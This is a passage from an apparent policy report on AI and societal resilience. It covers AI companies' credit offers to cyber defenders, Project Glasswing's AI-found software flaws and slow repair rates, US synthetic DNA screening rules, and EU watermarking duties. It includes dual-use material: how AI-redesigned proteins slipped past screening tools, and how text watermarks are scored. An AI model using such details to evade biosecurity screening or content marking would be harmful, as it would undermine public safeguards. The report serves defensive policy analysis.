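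Staff and equipment may limit the laboratory more than computing does. If it employed 150 researchers for five years, the credits would come to about £267,000 per researcher per year and the public money to £133,000. The public money would have to cover salaries, buildings, samples and sequencing machines. Finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge did not use all their model credits. An offer of "up to" a given amount may therefore cost the companies less than that amount, because they pay nothing for unused credits.

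However, credits can be worth more than their price if they come with access that isn't for sale. A biosecurity laboratory may need a model to answer detailed questions about dangerous viruses that the public version might refuse to answer. The Treasury's announcement does not mention such access, which might be more valuable to the laboratory than the discount.

Credits also tie research to a supplier. A team that builds its methods around one company's model has to redo some of that work if the company withdraws the model, changes it or raises the price when the gift runs out. Other researchers may be unable to repeat the results. The UK laboratory has some protection because its credits come from two rival companies. Cash gives recipients more freedom. The OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 community organisations in October 2026, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) explains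 that they may use any company's AI tools, or none.

OpenAI's $1 billion offer to utilities and other defenders, the largest offer of credits so far, also has a short deadline. Most of it is credit for OpenAI's own Daybreak cybersecurity service. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026), the company wants recipients to use the $1 billion within six months, or about $5.5 million a day. Six months is long enough to check a lot of old code but too short for a research programme, and a small utility might spend much of that time learning to use the service.

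### What early access found

Project Glasswing is the best evidence of what early access can achieve. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the project later expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

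Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, and that several were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Many of the partners could have paid for such a tool, so early access mattered more to them than the discount.

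Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results by 22 May:

| Open-source flaws | All severities | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 75 |

The estimates of what the model found are fairly reliable but exaggerate how serious the flaws were. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. If the rest are similar, the 6,202 flaws rated high or critical include almost 3,900 serious ones. One of those already fixed was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices.

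Maintainers had fixed only 6 per cent of the flaws reported to them, and 14 per cent of the serious ones. The Cloud Security Alliance also gives a figure of less than 1 per cent, which is misleading because it compares the 97 repairs in open-source projects with 10,000 flaws in the partners' own software, and Mozilla alone fixed more than 97 flaws.

### Why repairs lag behind

Part of the gap was due to timing. Maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and many of the reports were only weeks old. Anthropic may also have missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. The 90 days had passed for all of these reports by 20 August, so a count from after that date would be a much fairer test.

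But Anthropic admits that the number is also low because too few people are available to check and repair the flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, while others asked for unchecked reports, and the company sent 1,129 of these. Anthropic had not yet reported 827 confirmed flaws.

Companies that own their code can fix flaws much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a paid service using a weaker model, fixed more than 2,100 in its first three weeks. These flaws may have been easier to fix, and the customers chose what to scan. Even so, the contrast suggests that the speed of repair depends mainly on who has to do it. Unlike a company's engineers, volunteers can't be told to spend the week on security.

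Users then have to install the repairs, which can take even longer. IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) cites an average of 491 days for hospitals to apply critical security updates to their equipment. Users will also have more repairs to install. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many repairs as usual.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. Publishing the details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, which justifies keeping those details secret but not everything else. An independent auditor could examine the records confidentially and publish how many repairs each group of partners had made.

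The gap is dangerous because it leaves attackers more flaws to use. In the earlier calculation for a program with 100 flaws, defenders fixed every flaw they found. If they fix only a share *f* of those flaws, and *p* is again the chance that a tool finds any given flaw, attackers will know about an average of 100 × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*) flaws that they can still use.

| Share of found flaws that defenders fix | Left to attackers if the tool finds half of all flaws | Left to attackers if the tool finds 90 per cent |
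|---|---|---|
| 14% | 47 | 79 |
| 50% | 38 | 50 |
| 90% | 28 | 17 |
| 100% | 25 | 9 |

Any improvement in the tool helps attackers if defenders fix less than half of what they find, but a much better tool leaves attackers worse off if defenders fix nearly everything. Early access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool, so the calculation should use the share fixed by then. The 14 per cent in the table is Glasswing's early figure for the share of serious open-source flaws fixed, which has presumably risen since. The calculation also wrongly assumes that all flaws are equally useful to an attacker.

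Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare early access to quarantine in a pandemic. Early access provides time, but that time is wasted unless someone sorts the findings and gets the repairs to the people who need them. AI companies seem to agree. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* describes the aim as faster repair, and Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project that helps maintainers handle bug reports.

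### Operation Patchlight

IFP proposed a way to close this gap in August 2025, eight months before Glasswing. Under its proposal, Operation Patchlight, the US government would persuade AI companies to give the maintainers of important open-source software early access to each new generation of models, free or at a low price. In return, the government could offer the companies benefits such as faster approval of data centre sites.

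The proposal also includes cash, because IFP recognised that many maintainers wouldn't have time to use the models. Government, philanthropy and industry would provide $2.4 billion over three years. Non-profits that secure open-source software would receive $1.4 billion. They could use it to find flaws and write fixes with AI, and to pay people to check the results and contact maintainers. Alpha-Omega, which IFP wanted to expand, had previously received only a few million dollars. The other $1 billion would pay companies and non-profits to build tools for hospitals, power plants and other organisations with few security staff. A tool might help a hospital's only system administrator install an update without disrupting other software.

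AI companies would separately provide at least $1 billion a year in free or discounted model use for five years. IFP acknowledges that this would cost the companies much less than that, because they sell model use at a profit. New toolmakers could qualify even without one of the original grants, which should make it harder for the first winners to dominate the market.

OpenAI's Daybreak offer is as large as the credits IFP wanted from the whole industry in a year, but the matching money to pay people has not appeared on anything like the same scale. Governments also continue to fund finding weaknesses, though finding more will help only if someone has time to deal with them. The UK, for instance, is spending £70 million on a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure, in addition to its National Cyber Shield.

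The government's role in Patchlight has advantages beyond money. A company that runs its own access scheme decides who counts as a defender, and will tend to know its large customers better than a rural hospital. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, also want the US government to lead, because they consider the schemes run by Anthropic and OpenAI too limited. A government scheme would probably be slower, and officials might favour defence agencies over volunteers, but they could at least publish their criteria for who counts as a defender.

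A related problem is unequal access to repairs. OpenUK, which represents the open technology industry, warns that some companies now offer repaired versions of open-source software to paying customers or members first. The companies argue that publishing repairs immediately would help attackers more than defenders. This may be true, but people who can't pay have to wait for protection, even though the software belongs to everyone. Public funders could require that the repairs they fund reach everyone else after the shortest safe delay.

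### Taking money from the companies that create the risk

An AI company that funds research on the harm its products can do has a stake in the findings. It may prefer research on better defences to research that could lead to restrictions on its models. Researchers who depend on its money or models may avoid criticising it, even if nobody asks them to. Donations and credits can also serve as marketing, because a utility that learns to use Daybreak for free may pay for it later.

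The OpenAI Foundation is legally separate from the company but closely tied to it. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, co-founded the company. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*, Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition that monitors OpenAI, asks whether the OpenAI Foundation is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

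The foundation's wealth is itself a conflict of interest. By the end of 2025, its shares and rights to shares in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion. If it funded research that led to a safety law, and the law reduced OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than it approved in grants in eight months. A disaster involving OpenAI's models would probably also lower the value of those shares, so the foundation could have less money for resilience when society needs it most.

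There is still a good case for accepting the money. A donation makes the companies pay somewhat more towards preventing harm that falls mostly on other people. Refusing donations would leave some flaws unrepaired and some outbreaks undetected. Companies can also offer things that other donors can't, such as access to unreleased models.

The conflict of interest matters least when outsiders can easily check the result. If Anthropic pays for a repair to wolfSSL, other experts can test the repair, and it protects users whatever Anthropic's motives were. If OpenAI pays for a study of how dangerous its own model is, or how chatbots affect children, readers have to trust many judgements they can't see. Company money is therefore much better suited to building and repairing things than to assessing how much danger society faces.

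Donors can reduce the conflict by giving up control over selection. When OpenAI contributed to AISI's Alignment Project, it agreed that the institute would choose projects through its existing process, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Donors can also pool their money, as in the AI Safety Fund, which combines contributions from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with money from charitable donors. The fund's projects include one at the California Institute of Technology on a system to detect biological threats, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Pooling stops one company from steering research away from its own product, but all four would still lose from strict limits on the whole industry.

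### The case for independent funding

The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) argues for research funding that doesn't depend on AI companies. The forum and CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, consulted researchers and funders in ten countries about research on anticipating AI-enabled cyberattacks. Some of this research is about resilience, and some measures what AI models can do.

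They found that donors interested in AI safety seldom fund cybersecurity, that public cybersecurity programmes rarely cover advanced AI, and that reviewers from one field often misjudge proposals that combine both. Researchers outside a small group of government bodies and approved evaluators also depend on companies for access to the strongest models, and the companies can withdraw it. A team that can't afford much computing may underestimate what a model can do, because models perform better when the tester spends more on computing.

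The forum estimates that philanthropists spend $1 on AI safety and security research for every $400 invested in making AI more capable. The real gap is probably larger. In its notes, the forum puts philanthropic spending at around $200 million a year and investment in the hundreds of billions, but at a ratio of 1 to 400, investment would be only $80 billion.

Independent donors have weaknesses too. There are few of them, and one can disappear suddenly. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, for example, ended a fund that had committed about $30 million to AI safety. Independent donors are also slow. One American donor told the forum that five months from call to payment was the best case. In early 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, so a project could be out of date before its first payment arrived.

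The forum wants donors and researchers to agree on priorities and test faster ways of choosing projects. One option is a lottery like the one AISI considered for its systemic safety grants. Another is to treat strong disagreement among reviewers as a sign that a proposal may be unusually original. Both seem worth trying, although the forum would coordinate the work and so has an interest in the plan.

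In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation, a large American charity that doesn't depend on an AI company, announced $100 million over five years for technology and security. The funding's first priority is protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats. The forum emphasizes how donors divide the money more than the total. But Hewlett's $20 million a year is small next to the $1 billion in Daybreak credits, even allowing for the difference between the credits' list price and their cost.

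Independent funding also doesn't give researchers access to unreleased models. A government could legally require companies to provide access, but the forum notes that the rules emerging so far mostly benefit regulators and the evaluators they choose. In July 2026 the European Commission announced plans for a common approach to access, including what to do if a company restricts or withdraws a model. Independent researchers would benefit only if the final rules include them.

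## Screening of synthetic DNA orders as a condition of research funding

A government can sometimes increase resilience without a new budget by attaching a safety condition to research grants it already makes. The United States is doing this with synthetic DNA. Researchers with federal grants in the life sciences will have to buy it from suppliers that check each order and who placed it.

### What the companies sell and what they check

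DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, whose order carries genetic information. To order synthetic DNA, a customer sends a company a sequence as text, and the company builds the molecule and posts it. Scientists use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, gene therapies and diagnostic tests. About 200 companies make gene-length pieces, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy by staff of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work. Up to five times as many make only short strands. Some laboratories also own benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA on site.

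To screen an order, the supplier first uses software to compare it with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, an employee checks the customer's identity, employer and reasons for ordering. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a match does not automatically lead to a refusal.

AI adds to the risk because chatbots may help people with little training do laboratory work, and design tools can produce sequences that look unlike anything in screening databases. The evidence on chatbots is mixed. IFP describes a trial in which 153 novices did eight weeks of laboratory work. Chatbots from mid-2025 did not help them much with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but novices with a chatbot did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. A later analysis of the transcripts, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*,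 found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice. Today's models are much stronger, so the trial is a poor guide to what they can do.

However good an AI's advice or design is, someone still has to turn it into physical DNA. Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared more than 200 other possible points of intervention, such as pipettes and safety cabinets, and found none as promising as DNA orders.

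### Why a careful supplier loses money

No one is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so a supplier that skips screening will probably never face consequences. If an attack happened, investigators might not be able to trace the DNA to its maker. The supplier pays for screening, while almost all the benefit goes to the public.

Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes the problem from the point of view of a supplier's chief executive. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. A rival that doesn't screen may win the order. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told KPBS (2019) that the cost of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed.

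Most of that cost comes from checking customers, since good software for checking sequences is free. One study cited by IFP put the cost per customer at $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and found the AI-assisted checks at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so a human check would cost 7 to 20 per cent of the price of a new customer's first order. This matters little for a customer who orders every week, but it could wipe out the profit on a small one-off sale.

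A funding condition changes a supplier's incentive to screen by restricting where grant recipients can buy DNA. Suppose a supplier fills 10,000 orders a year at a profit of $20 each, and screening would cost it $30,000 a year. Under the condition, it loses every customer with a federal grant unless it screens. If those customers place 20 per cent of its orders, it would lose $40,000 in profit by not screening, so it should start. If they place only 10 per cent, it would lose $20,000, which is less than the cost of screening, so it has no financial reason to start.

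The US funding condition can also influence suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. This is only one company, but it is the most direct evidence that the condition has changed anyone's behaviour. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that US buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases, which gives many foreign suppliers a similar reason to comply.

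Evidence from open-access rules suggests that scientists are much more likely to comply with funding conditions when funders enforce them. Many research funders require scientists to make their papers free to read. In *Do authors comply when funders enforce open access to research?* (2018), Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto compared 12 funders and found that about two-thirds of the papers complied. The rate was around 90 per cent at the US National Institutes of Health, which can delay payments to scientists who don't comply, and much lower at some funders with weaker enforcement. Biology also had a well-established free archive, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference.

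### Twenty years from advice to rule

The idea of making screening a condition of research funding is almost as old as screening. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to a December 2006 recommendation by a federal advisory board. Six months earlier, a Guardian reporter had used an invented company name to order a short, modified piece of smallpox DNA. The government chose voluntary guidance over a funding condition, publishing the guidance in 2010 and revising it in 2023.

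President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made screening a condition of research funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the OSTP framework's two stages. From April 2025, suppliers were to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides against lists of controlled pathogens and toxins. From October 2026, they were to screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and look for dangerous functions as well as listed organisms. However, suppliers only had to declare that they complied with these requirements.

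On 5 May 2025, nine days after the planned start of the first stage, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the office took 18 months. Meanwhile, companies had to prepare for a second stage that might never apply. On 2 October, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the switch to screening by function was due in 11 days and the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised.

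The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the tools and the suppliers by trying to get past their checks.

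A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes effect in phases and applies in full from October 2027.

The screening requirement applies only to recipients of federal funding. Private funding pays for an estimated 25 per cent of research on human pathogens in the US. NTI notes that a supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may choose to screen everyone but doesn't have to, and that a supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to screen. A future president could also change the policy.

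Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening to the private market, but neither is law. The Senate bill would have the Commerce Department require all gene suppliers to screen orders. It would also create a place at NIST to test new biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of US DNA companies, have signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). NTI hopes for a combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

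### Britain, Europe and the international standard

| Instrument | Who must comply | Who checks | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy | Recipients of federal life sciences money, and suppliers that want to sell to them | NIST | Loss of funding, or of certification | Taking effect in phases until October 2027 |
| UK guidance | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Nobody, though the government has surveyed uptake | None | In use since October 2024 |
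| EU Biotech Act | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | National authorities, through audits | Up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| ISO 20688-2 | Companies that adopt it, or whose customers insist on it | Outside auditors, if the company hires them | Loss of certification or customers | Published in 2024 |

ISO 20688-2 is mainly a quality standard for making and testing synthetic genes, but its requirements include biosecurity screening. This helps spread screening, because a drug company that already insists on the standard for quality gets screening as well. But the standard applies only where companies choose it or a government writes it into law.

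The UK may move closer to the EU's approach. In the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, the government promises to decide within 12 months whether to make following the guidance a legal duty. The government surveyed suppliers and customers about their use of the guidance but did not include the results in the report. The results would be useful for comparison with the US condition, because the UK guidance gives similar advice but is not tied to research funding.

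A British cost-benefit analysis cited by IFP estimated that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. These figures imply costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of £210 million. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits depend on how likely a pandemic from synthetic DNA is and how often screening would prevent one, which nobody can measure. If the analysis overestimated the benefits by a factor of 3.5, the policy would only break even.

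### Whether suppliers and software catch what they should

Auditors can test screening by placing orders that a careful supplier ought to question. In the best-known public audit, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of a historical pandemic virus from 38 suppliers, and reported in 2024 that 36 had sent them. The result is alarming, but it does not amount to a 95 per cent failure rate, because a supplier may legally fill such an order once it is satisfied with the customer. An auditor also has to show that the customer should have looked suspicious.

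IFP reports heated debate about the methods of public studies that found screening inadequate. It says several unpublished studies, carried out with industry and government, reached the same conclusion and found that some suppliers that claimed to screen orders did so poorly. IFP's authors helped with one of these studies and saw evidence from two others. Keeping the studies unpublished is reasonable, since describing the weaknesses would help attackers, but it prevents outsiders from checking the findings.

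The software can fail too, even when a supplier uses it properly. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and several biosecurity organisations used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the sequences through four screening tools (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, 2025). They did not make any of the proteins. The tools missed many of the variants. After the developers repaired the software, it caught an average of about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work like the originals.

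This is a large improvement for a software update, and the researchers gave suppliers the patch before publishing the vulnerability. The remaining 3 per cent may overstate the danger. According to IFP, when scientists made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins didn't reliably keep their function. But the study used design tools from around 2023. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio warn that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate without further patches. A patch also does nothing at a supplier that doesn't screen, so IFP prioritises getting more suppliers to screen over improving the software.

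### Who paid for the tools

Many of the screening tools appeared before the government announced the funding condition in 2023, which suggests that the condition did not prompt the research.

| Period | Work | Who led or paid for it | Rules at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Blackwatch, one of the first screening programs | Craic Computing, with the supplier Blue Heron testing it | None |
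| 2009 | Shared screening protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium | Suppliers | Voluntary guidance in preparation |
| From 2017 | Software that predicts what a sequence does | IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder | Voluntary guidance |
| Early 2020s | Free tools such as the Common Mechanism and SecureDNA | Mainly charitable donors | Voluntary guidance |
| From 2024 | Test data and benchmarks for screening tools | NIST, with industry and researchers | Funding condition announced |
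| From 2024 | Classification of 1.1 million sequences by risk | Charitable donors, later also company membership fees | Funding condition published |

AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free tools: the Common Mechanism, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano. SeqScreen Nano descends from SeqScreen, which Advait Balaji, Todd Treangen and colleagues developed with IARPA funding and described in a 2022 paper. IARPA had asked researchers to find ways to recognise dangerous functions, much as DARPA asked its teams to find ways to translate C. Push funding therefore contributed a lot to the software behind today's rules, and the funding condition can't be credited with tools that came before it.

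The condition probably had more influence on how people measure the screening tools. A voluntary scheme can work without an agreed definition of a dangerous sequence, but a regulator needs one before it can punish a supplier for missing such a sequence. Companies had asked governments for a definition for nearly two decades. In February 2024, less than four months after Biden's order, NIST and a non-profit research consortium announced that they would develop safety tools for synthetic biology. Tyler Laird and colleagues later described a shared test set in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* (2025). The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of suppliers, tool developers and scientists, began classifying sequences the same year.

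The timing fits the idea that the condition led to this work but doesn't prove it. Growing concern about AI could have prompted both the condition and the work. The tools may also have led to the rules, since IFP argues that legislators are easier to persuade when advocates can point to free tools that keep costs low. Donors who expected a mandate had a reason to fund the tools in advance.

In the Wittmann study, Microsoft and the tool developers found and repaired the weakness without a legal duty to do so, which counts against the view that research needs a rule. But the developers had a reputation to protect, which a supplier that doesn't screen lacks.

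NIST could soon provide better evidence. If some tools fail its first test and pass a later one, their developers could say what they changed and whether they would have made those changes anyway. NIST could also record how many suppliers switched to a better tool before October 2027.

### Whether a standard speeds up research or freezes it

Mehta and Hopkins expect strict rules to create a market for screening services. As a precedent, they credit strict US drug-testing standards with creating early demand for testing companies that later sold their services abroad. Nearly all independent screening companies are already American. Suppliers required to screen may hire one of them instead of building their own system, which gives the screening company money to improve its product. Clear public standards also help small suppliers, who would otherwise struggle to compete with large companies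 that have their own compliance staff.

*Double-Edged DNA*, an older essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues instead for voluntary guidelines, because regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology moves. A government working group made the same argument for voluntary guidance in 2007. But 13 years passed between versions of the group's guidance, so being voluntary did not keep it up to date.

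A different danger is setting the legal minimum too low. In 2009 two large suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing human review with an automatic check against a preselected, continually updated list of worrying sequences. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough. After criticism they withdrew the plan within months, and both later helped found the consortium whose members still screen voluntarily. If a government had made the automatic check the legal minimum that summer, suppliers would have had little reason to do more.

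NIST's test could also give developers little reason to exceed the pass mark. Suppose NIST approves any tool that catches 90 per cent of its test sequences. One tool catches 91 per cent and costs $5,000 a year, while another catches 99 per cent and costs $20,000. Both pass, so most suppliers will buy the cheaper one. The developer of the better tool earns nothing for the extra 8 percentage points unless NIST raises the pass mark. If NIST announces now that the mark will rise to 98 per cent in two years, both developers have a reason to invest.

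In *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (2017), Knut Blind, Sören Petersen and Cesare Riillo use a survey of German companies to compare formal standards, which industry bodies agree on, with government regulation. In uncertain markets, regulation was associated with less efficient innovation and formal standards with more efficient innovation. In stable markets, the pattern reversed. DNA screening is an uncertain market, so the findings offer some general support for letting technical bodies set the details. However, other differences between the companies could explain these results, and the study measures commercial innovation, not protection of the public.

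The new US policy seems to take a sensible middle course. The White House has fixed the duty to screen, while NIST maintains the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, and can change its tests as attackers improve. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules based only on lists could quickly become obsolete as AI makes it easier to design unfamiliar sequences. But the unfinished 2024 plan demanded screening by function without explaining how to test for it, so companies couldn't measure whether they complied.

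NIST's procedures will matter as much as its standards. If each software update needs approval before release, an urgent repair like the one in the Wittmann study could be delayed for months. NIST could instead let developers release updates immediately and test them afterwards. NIST also needs staff, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts it will have the money to do so much work so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a news report in *Science*. Without regular new tests, the policy could become a checklist, as its critics fear.

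### Suppliers and machines outside the rules

Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030. A simple calculation shows why coverage matters. Suppose that an attacker picks suppliers at random and keeps trying, that screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and that each time an order is caught, there is a 50 per cent chance that the attacker gives up or is arrested. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 84 per cent if 30 per cent of suppliers screen, 44 per cent if 80 per cent do, and 18 per cent if all of them do. If suppliers refused orders but never reported them, and the attacker never gave up, the attacker would always eventually succeed. The calculation leaves out people deterred from trying by the fear of being caught, whom Sentinel Bio's more detailed model includes.

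About 25 per cent of gene suppliers are in the US and 11 per cent in the EU, so laws in both places would cover 36 per cent. China has another 33 per cent and no national screening rules, though its largest suppliers belong to the international consortium. Foreign suppliers that want American customers may also comply, but 80 per cent coverage still looks out of reach without China.

Researchers need to know which suppliers they may use, but a public list of certified suppliers also helps an attacker identify the others. IFP recommends against publishing such lists for this reason. A law that covered every supplier in a country would largely avoid the problem, which is a good argument for the bills in Congress.

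Another gap is that the US policy exempts strands under 50 nucleotides, which Esvelt considers a weakness. Monrad and colleagues say that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own because there are new ways of assembling DNA. SecureDNA can already check strands of 30 nucleotides with few false alarms. Spotting a suspicious pattern of orders across several suppliers is harder, because competitors would have to share information about their customers.

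The US policy goes furthest on benchtop machines. New ones must refuse any job that a verified tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is close to a technology-forcing rule, since manufacturers will have to build security that most machines lack. IFP believes cryptography can make screening work even on a machine with no internet connection. The policy doesn't cover machines already in laboratories, which Gronvall worries people could misuse. It only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them.

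As of November 2026, Sentinel Bio knew of nobody working full-time on the security of these machines. The new rule gives manufacturers a reason to hire someone, but each will mainly protect its own products. A shared, openly tested design would help all of them, and a grant or a directed programme could pay for that work now, while few of the machines are in use.

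## The EU's legal duty to mark AI-generated media

Since August 2026, the European Union has required companies whose AI systems produce images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it. Nobody knows how to do this reliably for every kind of content, whereas suppliers can mostly follow the US policy on DNA orders by using existing software.

### Watermarks, origin records and detectors

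A watermark is a faint pattern that an AI system puts into the content itself. In an image, it consists of tiny pixel changes that people can't see but a matching detector can find. In text, the system adjusts its choice of words. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains SynthID-Text, a method that Google developed and Anthropic has adapted. A language model usually has several acceptable options for the next word. The system draws a few candidates, gives each a score that depends on a secret key, and picks one through a knockout tournament that favours high scores. Someone with the key can then score a whole passage, and if the average is unusually high, the text probably came from that system. The method needs long passages and a free choice of words, so it works badly on short factual answers.

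A signed origin record is data attached to a file. It lists which tool made the file and which edits followed, and its cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has changed the record. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A record can hold far more detail than a watermark, but social media platforms often discard attached data automatically (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*).

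Some detectors don't need a mark because they are trained on thousands of real and fake examples to spot traces that AI tends to leave. Only these detectors have a chance of catching a fake from a tool that doesn't mark its output, which a careful criminal would use. They work as long as new fakes resemble the old ones. OpenAI withdrew its detector for AI-written text in 2023 because it was not accurate enough.

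A mark is good evidence that content came from AI, but a missing mark doesn't show that content is real, because it may have come from an AI tool that adds no marks.

### What Article 50 requires

The duty is in Article 50 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The article sets different requirements for companies that offer AI systems and businesses that publish what those systems make.

| Who | What Article 50 requires | Since |
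|---|---|---|
| Company offering a generative AI system launched on or after 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks on images, audio, video and text, so that others can detect them as AI-generated | 2 August 2026 |
| Company whose system was already on the market | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| Business or professional publishing AI content | A visible label on deepfakes, and on text about public matters that no person has properly reviewed | 2 August 2026 |
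| Private individual with no professional purpose | Nothing | – |
| Platform that only hosts other people's posts | Nothing under this article | – |

A deepfake here means AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would wrongly seem authentic. Deepfakes in satire and art need only a discreet disclosure (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). The law also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it.

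The December date comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It gave existing systems four extra months to add marks and left the other duties in Article 50 on their original timetable, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €300,000, while a large company with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million.

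The law requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost, the type of content and the state of the art, but it does not name a technique. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. According to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ, the code's main methods are signed, time-stamped records and watermarks that are hard to remove. Keeping logs of output, or a database of digital fingerprints to compare files against, is not enough by itself. Companies that sign the code also agree to offer the public a detection tool, normally for free. However, the code restricts less reliable checks, such as looking for watermarks in ordinary text, to specialists (PLMJ).

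The European Commission accepts the code's measures as a way for signatories to demonstrate compliance, whereas other companies must convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, 103 of them for the part on marking (European Commission (2026)). Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have signed that part. The image companies Midjourney and Stability AI and the voice company ElevenLabs were not listed as signatories, though the law still applies to them.

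### How hard the rule pushes

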